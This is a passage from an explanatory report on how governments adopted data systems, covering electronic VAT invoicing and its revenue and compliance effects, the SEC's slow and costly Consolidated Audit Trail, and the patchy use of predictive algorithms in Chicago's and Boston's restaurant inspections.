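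Central mandates probably helped too. Chile and Mexico could each impose one format on the whole country. Brazil is harder to explain this way because the tax involved is a state tax. The Brazilian states shared the work, and the treasury of Rio Grande do Sul runs one of the processing services that back each other up. Agreement on a common format may therefore matter more than a single central authority.

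Tax administrations also learned from one another through the Inter-American Center of Tax Administrations (CIAT). The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) provided money and technical help in 17 countries and all Brazilian states, according to CIAT's *Electronic invoicing*. This help plausibly sped up later adopters, who could copy a working system, but Chile had no national system to copy in 2003. The bank wrote this account of its own work and did not compare these countries with similar ones that received no help.

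### Did firms pay more tax?

Peru required different groups of firms to switch to electronic invoicing at different times, which let Bellon and colleagues (2022) compare firms that had switched with firms that had not, using tax records covering more than 53,000 firms. Firms that switched reported over 5% more sales, purchases and value added in the first year, and Waseem puts the effect at 10–15% by the fourth quarter after adoption. A second Peruvian study, summarised by ICTD, found that firms outside the system reported more sales once their trading partners had joined. But these firms also became less likely to keep trading with those partners, possibly because some wanted to avoid the tax authority's attention.

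From 2007, São Paulo tackled the break in the chain at the shop by giving cash rewards and lottery tickets to consumers who asked for a receipt with their taxpayer number on it. Consumers could check online whether the shop had reported the sale. Naritomi compared retailers, who sell to consumers, with wholesalers, who mostly do not, before and after the programme began. According to Barreix and Zambrano, the programme raised firms' reported earnings by 22% over four years. Tax revenue rose less, by 9.3% after subtracting the rewards in Naritomi's 2019 published version, partly because firms also reported more expenses. Her result combines the effects of the receipts, the rewards and the threat of complaints, so it does not show what electronic reporting would have achieved alone.

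The effect of electronic invoicing also depends on whether anyone checks. Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues (2024), in *E-invoicing, Tax Audits and VAT Compliance*, followed 4,897 Rwandan firms from 2012 to 2019. They compared firms that had been audited or had adopted electronic invoicing with firms in neither group, matching them on the risk scores the tax authority used to choose whom to audit.

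| Change in a firm's yearly VAT payment | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Electronic invoicing, no audit | +$5,700 (weak evidence) |
| Audit of a firm without electronic invoicing | +$6,700 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Audit of a firm with electronic invoicing | +$33,400 |

The last figure is slightly more than the average firm in the sample paid in a whole year. The researchers suggest that an auditor with a digital record of sales can show a firm how much the authority knows, and the firm then reports more carefully. However, payments varied so widely that a few large firms may have strongly influenced the average, and the sample included only firms that filed a return every year. The evidence that electronic invoicing made audits more effective was only marginally statistically significant.

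A field experiment in Tanzania supports the same conclusion. Bachas and Manang (2025), whose results Waseem reports, tested surprise inspections and taxpayer education in shops that were supposed to use fiscal tills. Recorded daily sales rose by about 2% and the number of receipts by 4%, mainly at larger firms. Education without inspections had no effect.

In the studies Waseem reviewed, revenue gains ranged from 5% to 48%, with most estimates near the lower end. The 48% gain came from sales machines in Ethiopia. Kenya introduced fiscal tills in 2005 but had no lasting revenue increase that anyone could attribute to them.

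Short summaries can exaggerate such results. According to CIAT's website, declared revenues in Mexico rose by 14% in the three years after electronic invoicing became mandatory. An IDB summary describes the 14% as an average annual rise in VAT collection as a share of GDP, which would be an enormous effect. The study of Mexico in Barreix and Zambrano's book, which both summaries cite, found increases of about 6.5% in business income tax.

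### What reporting costs small firms

A rise in tax revenue is not by itself a benefit to society, because the money comes from somebody else. Waseem weighs the effects with a formula from Keen and Slemrod:

Change in welfare = (φ − 1) × extra revenue − φ × extra administrative cost − extra compliance cost

Here φ is the value to society of one more euro of public money. Waseem sets it at 1.5, an estimate from spending on school buildings in California.

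If a firm pays €100 in VAT and electronic reporting raises this by 24%, the mid-range figure that Waseem uses, the extra €24 is worth 0.5 × 24 = €12 to society. Administration costs about 1% of revenue, or €0.24, which becomes €0.36 after the formula's weighting. That leaves €11.64, so the system is worth having only if it adds less than this to the firm's own costs.

A survey in Pakistan found that the smallest firms spent more than 100% of the VAT they paid on preparing their returns, while the largest spent about 15%. More than three-quarters of these costs came from a requirement to report every transaction. If that share is the same for all firms, reporting costs the smallest firms more than €75 for every €100 of VAT they pay, and the largest just over €11. By this calculation, the system's benefits barely exceed its costs among large firms, and it does great harm among small ones.

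The true balance could be worse, because most estimates of the revenue gain are below 24%. It could also be better, because Pakistani firms had to compile a list of transactions every month, and software that sends each invoice automatically may cost much less to use. Small firms may also yield larger gains, since the Peruvian effect was concentrated among them.

Rwanda's first devices were expensive, especially for small firms. One evaluation put the upfront cost at four years of VAT payments. In 2017 the tax authority introduced software that it installed for free. In Deloitte surveys of businesses elsewhere, the share that expected electronic invoicing mainly to simplify compliance fell from 59% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, while the share that expected more complexity rose from 10% to 25%.

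Waseem recommends starting with large taxpayers and asking less of small ones. This would lose little revenue at first, because the largest 20% of firms typically pay more than 80% of VAT. But if a sawmill is exempt, the tax authority receives no sales data from it to check against the furniture maker's deduction.

### Data that nobody uses

Several Latin American tax authorities collected data from fiscal tills but made little or no use of it, according to Barreix and Zambrano. They warn that taxpayers become less afraid of being caught once they think the data is going unused. Pires and colleagues also think that collecting and storing data is unlikely to change taxpayers' behaviour for long, and that a half-finished system may be less effective than none.

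Even an authority that wants to use the data can have too many discrepancies to investigate. In Uganda, Almunia and colleagues (2024) compared what pairs of firms reported about their trade with each other in the same month and found that their reports disagreed in 79% of cases. Many mismatches were mistakes rather than fraud. If the reports in the table example disagreed too, staff would have to work out whether the furniture maker had invented a €20 deduction or the sawmill had mistyped a number, and they would face the same question for most pairs of trading firms in the country. Treating every irregularity as fraud can do serious damage, as when the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents in the childcare benefits affair.

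Rwanda's tax authority also found widespread mismatches after it introduced electronic billing, often because only one of the two firms in a transaction had reported it. The authority later began automatically comparing the sales on income tax returns with the totals from the billing machines.

A more ambitious use of the data is to fill in firms' tax returns for them. About 80% of tax administrations receive data directly from businesses' systems, but only about 40% can prefill VAT returns, according to the OECD's *Tax administration digitalisation and digital transformation initiatives*. Chile began to develop prefilled VAT returns in 2011 and introduced them in August 2017, fourteen years after it launched electronic invoicing. Taxpayers filed 1.2 million returns under the new system in its first four months. A firm whose records differ from the authority's draft has to sort out the difference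 with its supplier, so the two firms with direct knowledge of the sale do much of the checking.

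## Why did US securities regulators need fourteen years to see all trading in one system?

To reconstruct a few minutes of trading, a securities regulator has to connect records from many brokers and exchanges, because one investor's order can pass through several firms and be split between different places. A tax authority checking a sale only has to compare the records of two firms. In May 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a single system for reconstructing trading, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). An audit trail is a time-stamped record of every order and trade. The exchanges did not report the CAT complete until July 2024, and it still covers only stocks and options, not futures, which another agency regulates.

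Building the system was hard, but nearly half of the fourteen years passed before anyone could start. The competing exchanges first had to agree on a plan, and the SEC then had to approve it. The exchanges and brokers have argued about who should pay ever since.

### What a regulator has to link

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to sell 10,000 shares. The broker sends 6,000 to one exchange and passes the other 4,000 to a second broker, which sends them to another exchange. The 6,000 shares sell in three trades, and the second broker cancels its order for the 4,000 before anyone buys them. To follow the fund's order, a regulator needs records from two brokers and two exchanges, each with its own numbering system.

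The CAT links such records in what its rules call a daisy chain, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a request for public comment. When one firm passes an order to another, both report an identifier for that step. Software joins the steps that share an identifier and gives the whole chain a single number. If a firm reports the wrong identifier, the chain breaks and the firm has to send a correction. Firms report by 8 a.m. the day after the trade, but regulators get corrected, linked data six days after the trade, so the CAT can help them investigate misconduct but not stop it as it happens.

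Investors can use several brokers, so each customer also needs a code that stays the same at all of them. The brokers' clocks have to agree too. Suppose a trader uses a trick called spoofing to buy shares cheaply. He places a large sell order through one broker, intending to cancel it, so that others expect the price to fall. Twenty milliseconds later he buys through a second broker, and ten milliseconds after that he cancels the sell order. If the first broker's clock runs 40 milliseconds slow, the brokers' records will show that he cancelled 30 milliseconds before he bought, and he will look innocent. Under rules that the SEC proposed in November 2026, most clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). A 40-millisecond error would be within that limit, so the brokers' records alone would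 still not settle this case.

### Separate records and the crash of 6 May 2010

For decades regulators asked brokers about their trades using questionnaires printed on blue paper. An electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s, and regulators still use it, under the name "blue sheets". Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they would show the spoofer's purchase but not the order he cancelled.

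Two better systems came out of legal settlements with the SEC. A 1996 settlement required the body now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers on the industry's behalf, to build an audit trail for stocks listed on Nasdaq. A settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to do the same for their market. The Nasdaq system, called the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), was in use by the end of the 1990s. Counting from then, the SEC took about thirteen years to adopt a binding rule for the CAT, in July 2012, though an audit trail for one market is much simpler than one for all of them.

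On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was at one point down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, from the previous day's close. It recovered much of the loss within half an hour. A few shares briefly traded at one cent. The staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, took almost five months to publish their account of what had happened.

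Separate trading records were hard to combine. Staff first had to translate them into one format, which introduced errors. They then had to match some sets of records by hand, because the sets shared no identifying field, or only fields too imprecise to tell similar orders apart.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 became the standard argument for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), but the SEC had almost certainly begun work on the CAT before then, since it published its proposal only twenty days after the crash. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) also traced the crash partly to a very large sale of stock-index futures, which the CAT does not cover. With the CAT, investigators would have seen what happened to the stocks much sooner, but they would still have needed the CFTC's futures data to explain it.

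### Where the fourteen years went

The dates below come mainly from a timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017).

| Stage | Months | Who had to agree or do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to rule (May 2010 to July 2012) | 26 | SEC |
| Rule to first plan (to September 2014) | 26 | Exchanges and FINRA, jointly |
| First plan to approval (to November 2016) | 26 | SEC |
| Approval to choice of contractor (to January 2017) | 2 | Exchanges and FINRA |
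| First contractor to its replacement (to February 2019) | 25 | Thesys Technologies |
| Replacement to first broker reports (to June 2020) | 16 | FINRA and brokers |
| First broker reports to completion (to July 2024) | 49 | FINRA, exchanges, brokers and SEC |

The SEC first proposed that firms report in real time, but after they objected to the cost, the final rule gave them until the next morning. The SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to write a plan for the system together within 270 days, rather than commissioning the system itself. The group, which included eighteen exchanges by 2016, took 26 months with the SEC's permission, then replaced its whole plan in February 2015. The SEC took fourteen months to publish the new version for comment and almost seven more to approve it. The exchanges and FINRA paid for the planning and early construction, and expected to recover part of the money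 from brokers later.

In January 2017 the group chose Thesys Technologies to build and run the system. Exchanges were due to start sending data that November but started a year late. The delay is the most likely reason the group replaced Thesys in February 2019 with FINRA, which had run OATS for about twenty years. The first brokers were reporting sixteen months later. FINRA had a head start because the exchanges were already sending data, but the group might still have saved much of the two years with Thesys by choosing FINRA at the outset.

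The pandemic caused little delay. Brokers were due to start reporting in April 2020, but the SEC let them wait until June. They then joined in five phases. The SEC also granted temporary exemptions from requirements that the system did not yet meet, including one for an online search tool in December 2020.

Privacy concerns changed the system more than the pandemic did. Under the 2016 plan, brokers had to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to the consolidated audit trail (CAT). In 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its database of company filings the year before, which made a central store of investors' details look riskier. In March 2020 the SEC stopped requiring Social Security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth, so the CAT needed another way to recognise the same customer at different brokers. Names and addresses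 were still required, and the exchanges had to have the customer database working before the CAT could count as complete. Seven months after the exchanges reported that the CAT was complete, the SEC stopped requiring names and addresses for individual Americans. In January 2026 it ended the requirement for everyone else and ordered the exchanges to delete what they had collected. Some of the work needed to finish the CAT therefore went into a customer database that regulators had in complete form for only a few months.

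For the first ten years the exchanges and FINRA had little financial reason to hurry. In May 2020 the SEC set four deadlines and ruled that the exchanges and FINRA would recover less from brokers if they missed them, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). They still took four more years. The penalty may have prevented a longer delay, but nobody can say how much time it saved because there is only one audit trail to observe.

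### From $56 million to $249 million a year

In 2016 the SEC expected the central database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. In November 2024 the exchanges and FINRA approved a 2025 budget of about $249 million.

Trading had grown far more than the planners expected. They had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Options contributed heavily, with the median number of quotes per day rising from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The last column is the cloud computing fees, taken from an SEC order in the Federal Register (2026), divided by the number of events.

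| Year | Events | Cloud fees | Fees per trillion events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 million |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 million |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 million |

Cloud fees alone were more than twice the whole 2016 estimate. But that estimate works out at $3.8 million per trillion records, while the first 2025 budget comes to about $1.6 million per trillion events at 2024 volumes. A "record" in the plan may not be quite the same as an "event" in the later counts, but such a large difference suggests that the CAT handled each piece of data more cheaply than the SEC had expected. The total was higher because there was far more data. A system that has to record everything costs more as firms become more active, and the CAT took so long to build that their activity outgrew what the plan had allowed for.

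The exchanges could not make the largest savings until the SEC relaxed its own requirements. It began in December 2024 by allowing cheaper processing and storage of options quotes. In September 2025 it no longer required software to link orders by noon the next day, and it let the exchanges do less reprocessing of late records, store less data and stop providing the search tool. In March 2026 the SEC made many of these changes permanent, allowed the deletion of data older than three years and approved a cap on spending. The SEC (2026) expected the March changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, which the exchanges and FINRA had already cut to $188 million. They set the 2026 budget at about $156 million.

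They had also worked out a larger package of savings, worth $70 million to $90 million a year, but did not submit it. Brokers' representatives had objected that parts of it would raise brokers' own costs. One proposal, for example, would have given brokers less time to correct their data. Making the central database cheaper can mean more work for the firms that send it data. In April 2026 the SEC was still asking those firms what reporting cost them.

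### Who should pay?

The charge per share is the system's annual budget divided by the number of shares investors trade in a year, with each option counted as the shares it represents. The exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third. Investors trade at least 10 billion shares on a typical day, or about 2.5 trillion a year. Even without counting options, a budget of $156 million comes to about six cents per thousand shares, or two cents for each of the three.

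But these amounts would add up to $26 million a year for a broker that handled a quarter of all buying and a quarter of all selling. Between 2017 and 2022, the exchanges and FINRA made at least four unsuccessful proposals to charge brokers. The SEC approved this formula only in September 2023, and until then the exchanges and FINRA paid the cost themselves.

The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, challenged the formula in court and won in July 2025. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit found that the SEC had failed to justify letting exchanges pass their third of the costs on to brokers, who could then have ended up paying for everything. The court also faulted the SEC for leaving the system's actual costs out of its economic analysis, but it did not object to the split into thirds. The exchanges stopped billing brokers that November and drew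 on reserves. The company they jointly own to run the CAT warned the SEC that the system might not survive without a new source of money.

In March 2026 the SEC approved nearly the same formula, but banned the exchanges from directly passing on their third of the costs and ruled out billing brokers after March 2028. The association returned to court eight days later. A new charge would cover costs from May to December 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Self Regulatory Organizations Miami International Securities Exchange LLC Notice of Filing* (2026).

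The people who decided what the CAT should do did not pay for it. The SEC could require a feature without paying for it from its own budget. Each exchange had one vote on the committee that ran the system, as did FINRA, which complained that four groups of commonly owned exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers had no vote, and a 2022 court ruling prevents the SEC from giving them one on such a committee. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by SIFMA, the main trade association for brokers, blames these arrangements for the cost overruns. SIFMA has an interest in moving the cost away from brokers, but exchanges including Nasdaq and Cboe also supported paying for the CAT from the SEC's budget.

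The SEC has now proposed to take over the system. In August 2026 its chairman told the exchanges that he wanted this change and that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). The formal proposal followed on 20 November, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027. Firms would report largely the same data, but directly to the SEC or a contractor it appoints, and Congress would approve the funding.

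Investors would probably still pay, because by law the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which charge their brokers, who charge their customers. More importantly, the SEC would have to defend the cost of its own requirements to Congress. That could impose the discipline that has been missing, but it would also let Congress weaken the system by underfunding it.

### Is the system worth having?

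The best argument for the CAT is that some misconduct can't be detected in any smaller set of records. The spoofer in the example used two brokers, and neither could see all his orders. Without the CAT, a regulator would have to suspect him already to know which brokers to ask. The CAT is also the only source that gives regulators individual orders from all the stock and options markets. FINRA shut down OATS in 2021, so closing the CAT without a replacement would leave regulators with less information than they had in 2010. Atkins has said that the CAT's costs "ballooned beyond belief", but his own proposal would keep nearly all the data.

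These points show that regulators value the CAT, but not that it has reduced manipulation. Testing that would require knowing how many cases it uncovered that older records would have missed. The SEC itself asked the public in April 2026 whether the system was necessary.

Opponents also object to the CAT for reasons other than cost. Some object on privacy grounds, because it records the trades of millions of investors who are not suspected of wrongdoing. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the American Securities Association's chief executive, who called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed people to warrantless surveillance and foreign hackers. A lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data had strengthened such fears. Other opponents have gone to court to challenge the SEC's authority to require the system, which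 the SEC maintains it has under existing law.

Removing names from the CAT answers part of the privacy objection, since a thief would now find codes instead. But regulators can still use the codes to follow one customer across brokers, and they can ask a broker for the customer's name. Whether removing names is an adequate safeguard depends on how strictly the SEC controls those requests. The change has also made the CAT less convenient, because investigators who need a name have to go back to the blue sheets or write to the broker. This seems a reasonable tradeoff, because an investigator can usually spot a suspicious pattern before knowing who is behind it.

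### Two other SEC projects

The SEC moved faster with MIDAS, a market data system that it also bought after the 2010 crash. The seller was Tradeworx, a high-speed trading firm, and the SEC had the system running by 2013. MIDAS combines the public feeds of prices and trades with more detailed feeds that the exchanges sell. An earlier system, EDGAR, lets companies file their annual reports and other disclosures electronically. The SEC began it as a pilot with volunteers in 1984 and made it mandatory in phases between 1993 and 1996.

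| | EDGAR | MIDAS | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | Companies' public disclosures | Market data that anyone can see or buy | Confidential orders and customer codes |
| Who had to change what they did | Thousands of companies | Almost nobody outside the SEC | Exchanges and brokers |
| How the SEC got it | A contractor built it for the SEC | Bought from a trading firm | Ordered exchanges and FINRA to provide it |
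| Time taken | 12 years from pilot to full mandate | Under 3 years from the crash | 14 years from proposal |

MIDAS had a narrow scope, used data already on sale and came from a firm that had built the technology for its own trading. Because it had all three advantages, its quick adoption alone can't show which mattered most, though the other two projects provide a little evidence.

EDGAR suggests that public data alone does not make adoption fast. EDGAR still took twelve years, even though companies already had to publish these documents and nobody had to link them across markets or synchronise clocks. The limits of computers in 1984 explain some of the delay, but thousands of companies also had to change how they filed, just as brokers later had to change their systems for the CAT.

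Buying a system is not a sufficient explanation either. Thesys, the contractor that the exchanges replaced, was an affiliate of Tradeworx. People from the same business quickly supplied a system that collected existing feeds, but had trouble with one that had to take in confidential data from many organisations under a plan that nineteen of them had negotiated. The jobs differed too much for a fair test of the supplier, but the contrast suggests that buying from an experienced firm helps mainly when its existing product is close to what the regulator needs.

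The most likely main cause is therefore the project's scope, especially the number of outsiders who had to agree or change their systems. MIDAS needed no new reporting rule, no vote among exchanges and no formula for charging brokers. But it was quicker to set up partly because it does less. It cannot follow an order from the investor through several brokers to a trade or cancellation, so it would not have caught the spoofer.

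The SEC might have shortened the wait without giving up that ability. FINRA had extended OATS to all exchange-listed stocks by 2011, and it added data from other exchanges for which it did regulatory work. The SEC could have required the remaining exchanges to supply matching data and added options and customer codes later. This would have left gaps at first, and the exchanges might have resisted handing so much of the job to FINRA, although they did so anyway in 2019.

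## Why did health inspectorates make so little use of tools that worked in trials?

Chicago's health department began scheduling restaurant inspections with a prediction model in February 2015, within four months of the end of a two-month trial. Unlike the Consolidated Audit Trail, the model needed no vote among exchanges and no new software at the businesses being inspected. The city released the code for free, but a year later only one other local government had adopted it. Boston tried a similar tool in 2016. The restaurants the tool picked had far more violations than the ones inspectors picked, but the city dropped it after a few years.

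Building these tools was easy compared with getting inspectors to follow them, or showing that they made food any safer.

### How Chicago predicted violations

Chicago had about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food establishments, or over 400 each. About 15% of inspections found a critical violation, usually food kept at the wrong temperature. CityLab's *Chicago Is Predicting Food Safety Violations. Why Aren't Other Cities?* reports that for years the department had gone down its list and made sure every establishment was visited in the required time, so a dangerous kitchen could easily be inspected last.

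City analysts, with help from the insurer Allstate and a local consulting group, built a model that estimates the probability that an inspection will find at least one critical violation. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, explain how it works. The model multiplies each of sixteen inputs by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

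p = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

Ten of the inputs describe the restaurant, its surroundings and the day of the visit, including violations at the last inspection, the time since then, alcohol and tobacco licences, the temperature, and nearby burglaries and sanitation complaints. The other six record which group of inspectors carried out the last inspection. The city sorted inspectors into six groups, each named after a colour, to hide their identities. The analysts set the weights using 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014.

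Inspectors did not visit any restaurant sooner because of the trial, which took place in September and October 2014. The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* reports that they made 1,637 visits in their normal order and found critical violations at 258 establishments. Afterwards, analysts calculated each establishment's probability of a critical violation. They reordered the same visits on paper, putting the highest probabilities first and keeping the same number of visits each day, and worked out when inspectors would have reached each of the 258.

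If an inspector found a critical violation on 20 October at a restaurant that the model would have moved up to 10 September, that counts as 40 days sooner. If the model would have delayed another failing restaurant's inspection from 5 September to 25 September, that counts as 20 days later. The average across all 258 restaurants was 7.4 days sooner, which the city rounded to seven and a half. The standard deviation was 25 days, so the change varied widely between restaurants.

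Inspectors had found 141 of the 258 in the first half of their visits. They would have found 178 in the model's order and all 258 in a perfect order, so the model would have closed a little under a third of the gap.

This calculation assumes that a kitchen with a violation on 20 October already had it on 10 September. That is doubtful for the most common critical violations, because Kannan and colleagues found that temperature problems were more frequent in summer.

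### Risky restaurants or strict inspectors?

The strongest inputs in the model were the groups of inspectors.

| Inspector group | Inspections that found a critical violation | Weight if this group made the last visit |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | 40.6% | 1.555 |
| Blue | 26.5% | 0.950 |
| Orange | 13.6% | 0.202 |
| Green | 9.5% | −0.244 |
| Yellow | 5.8% | −0.697 |
| Brown | 2.4% | −1.306 |

A weight of 1.555 multiplies the odds of a critical violation by e^1.555, or about 4.7, while a critical violation at the last inspection, with a weight of 0.427, multiplies them by only about 1.5. Other things being equal, a restaurant that passed its last inspection under a purple inspector therefore ranks above one that failed under a brown inspector. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory could drop every input except the inspector's identity and still get almost the same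 results.

Purple inspectors may have been stricter, or they may have worked in places with worse restaurants. The data can't show which explanation is right, but differences in strictness are plausible because a study of 167,574 inspections in Tennessee, which Kannan and colleagues cite, found that results varied greatly between inspectors.

What the trial achieved depends on which explanation is right. If the restaurants last visited by purple inspectors really were worse, the model would have sent inspectors to dangerous kitchens sooner. If purple inspectors were stricter and tended to return to the same restaurants, it would mainly have moved their citations to earlier dates. The simulated schedule put all 99 of these restaurants among the first 234 visits, roughly the first nine days of the two months. Purple inspectors could hardly have made all 99 visits themselves, and if other inspectors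 had gone instead, a prediction that depended on purple inspectors' strictness would have failed.

Using the inspector's identity is also unfair to restaurants, which do not choose who inspects them. Kannan and colleagues recommended removing it from the model.

### Chicago after the trial

After 2015, both routine inspections and those prompted by customers' complaints found critical violations more often. If the model had led inspectors to problems sooner, complaint inspections should have found them less often, or at least no more often. City staff told Kannan and colleagues that changes to the inspection programme, made after feedback from the state health department, could explain the increase. Those changes could also have hidden a real benefit from the model, and there was no comparison group that might have revealed it.

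Danielle DuMerer, the city's chief information officer, later said that the model helped inspectors find critical violations 25% faster, according to Roepe's article for the computer company Dell. But once the model set the schedule, nobody could observe when inspectors would have reached the same restaurants without it.

The share of visits that find a violation can also be misleading when comparing tools, because a tool that picks out a few likely violators will have a higher rate than one that has to rank every restaurant. Chicago tried another system, FINDER, which used Google users' searches and locations to identify restaurants that might have made people ill. Between November 2016 and March 2017, 52.3% of the inspections it prompted found a violation, compared with 22.7% of routine inspections. But FINDER picked out only 132 establishments, while inspectors made 9,495 routine visits.

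The department also had too few inspectors to visit every establishment as often as the law required. In 2015, the model's first year, 43.9% of high-risk establishments received their two required inspections, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds Only 43.9% of Restaurants and Similar Establishments Received All Required*. Among low-risk establishments, such as bars, 24.8% received their one required visit in two years. The inspector general recommended adding 56 inspectors to the existing 38, and the city thought it could hire 20, CBS News reported.

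This shortage increased both the benefit of a good ranking and the harm from a bad one. Chicago meant to use the model to schedule inspections, but if inspectors never reach the end of the list, the model also helps determine which establishments get inspected at all. A restaurant with a mistakenly low score could then go unvisited, with no new inspection to correct the mistake.

Chicago was still using the model when Kannan and colleagues published their analysis in 2019, but the city had adopted a new food code in July 2018 with different categories of violation. The model therefore needed new training data, or at least a way to match the old categories to the new ones. The public copy of the model's source code, City of Chicago's *food-inspections-evaluation*, did not change between April 2019 and August 2024. The city may have stopped using the model or maintained a private version.

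### Free code, few takers

Chicago published its code in November 2014 so that other cities could adapt it. By January 2016 only Montgomery County, Maryland, had done so, according to CityLab (quoted in Braverman, 2016, *Chicago leads in predicting food safety violations*). The county hired a company, Open Data Nation, which reported that in the first month of a two-month test, inspectors found 27% more violations than under normal practice, and found them three days earlier.

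By September 2016 the reported gains had grown to 49% more violations, found 12 days sooner (Nyczepir, 2016). Both sets of figures came from people who made or promoted the tool, so they are weak evidence. Nyczepir also reported that setup took two months on average if a city's data was available and fairly clean, a condition that many health departments may not meet.

In 2016 the Johns Hopkins researchers built models for Denver, Raleigh and Syracuse that predicted violations about as well as Chicago's had. But the useful inputs differed by city. The inspector's identity helped predict violations in Raleigh but seemed not to in Denver. In Syracuse, one postal district appeared risky because of the types of food business there. A city could copy Chicago's method, but it had to work out its own inputs and weights. The success of the researchers' models also does not show that health departments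 ever used them.

DuMerer gave a similar reason why another city could not use the code unchanged. Local laws differ, so cities record and assess violations differently. She advised other cities to compare their data with Chicago's and run a pilot first. Chicago had also received $1 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies in 2013 to develop data-based decision-making, according to the City of Chicago (2015). A department without such a grant would have had to find its own staff and money for this work.

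Another obstacle may be a lack of data or technical skill. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 29 health departments, covering 37 large US cities, in which departments that did not use algorithms most often gave this explanation. Yet every department had records of past inspections, and the same researchers' experiment in Boston suggests that those records might have been enough.

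### The Boston experiment

Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors, who decided for themselves which restaurants in their area to visit. They were supposed to inspect each restaurant twice a year but managed this for only about 40%. The head inspector wanted them to prioritize the greatest risks to public health and to keep travel short where possible.

Boston compared three ways of choosing restaurants to inspect between 1 February and 25 March 2016. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) names the city. Their 2022 account, which has fuller results, does not, but its dates and numbers of restaurants are the same.

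Before each two-week period, inspectors ranked the restaurants they planned to visit. The city's data team then made two more rankings. The simple one used each restaurant's average number of violations per past inspection, so a restaurant with 3, 5 and 10 violations would score 6. The complex one used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used detailed inspection records and data from the review site Yelp, including the text of reviews, star ratings and opening hours.

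The complex model came from a contest with more than 700 entrants. Boston chose the runner-up over the winner because its staff expected the runner-up to be much easier to run.

The data team combined the top restaurants from all three rankings, shuffled them and gave each inspector a single list. Inspectors knew the team had used data to add restaurants likely to have violations, but the city did not tell them an algorithm had made the choices.

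Inspectors visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists. The main analysis covers those that at least one method had ranked in its top 20. Violations counted for one point if they were minor, two if they were critical, and five if they could directly cause illness.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Visited | Average points when visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
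| Simple rule only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex model only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Two or more methods | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the contest entry. The trial was too small to show that they were equally good, since the true difference could have been about four points in either direction. But a health department could calculate the simple rule in a spreadsheet, and the restaurants chosen by either method had far more violations than those the inspectors chose themselves.

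Inspectors nevertheless visited their own choices twice as often as restaurants that only an algorithm had picked. Nearly all of them showed this preference, so it was not due to a few stubborn individuals. They visited 57 of the 205 restaurants that only one algorithm had ranked highly, a use gap of 72%, even though these restaurants were already on their lists.

The averages in the table give a rough idea of how many points inspectors missed as a result. If they had made the same 280 visits but followed the mixture on their lists, they would have found about 12% more points. If they had visited only restaurants that at least one algorithm had picked, they would have found about 41% more. These estimates assume that the restaurants they skipped were as bad as similar ones they visited. The researchers found no sign that inspectors had selected especially high-ranked restaurants from the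 algorithms' lists, but nobody knows how the unvisited restaurants would have scored.

### Were the inspectors wrong to depart from the lists?

An inspector may have a good reason to skip a restaurant with a high score. It might be on the far side of the district, or another restaurant might be overdue for a visit. A manager in one of the other cities gave the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier and more likely to neglect hygiene when the season starts. A model that uses only past inspections could miss this.

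When city staff asked Boston's inspectors why they had departed from the lists, the most common answer was that the rankings ignored distance. But an unvisited restaurant chosen by an algorithm was often closer than the one they went to next. The restaurants inspectors chose themselves had gone slightly longer without an inspection, an average of 181 days compared with 165 for the simple rule's choices and 153 for the complex model's, but chance could explain the difference. Inspectors also did not find more of the most serious violations or focus on more popular restaurants. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the research, concludes that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to serve other goals, but without improving the outcomes.

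Inspectors' rules of thumb may explain some of their choices. People involved in the trial said inspectors expected more violations at older businesses, chains, seafood restaurants and cheaper places. The restaurants that only inspectors ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 years for the simple rule's choices and 1.7 for the complex model's. In Chicago's data, however, having a licence more than four years old slightly reduced a business's predicted risk.

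Dislike of algorithms is a less likely explanation, because the city mentioned no such dislike and inspectors reportedly welcomed the use of data. Friendships with restaurant owners are also unlikely to explain much, because inspectors moved to a different area every two years.

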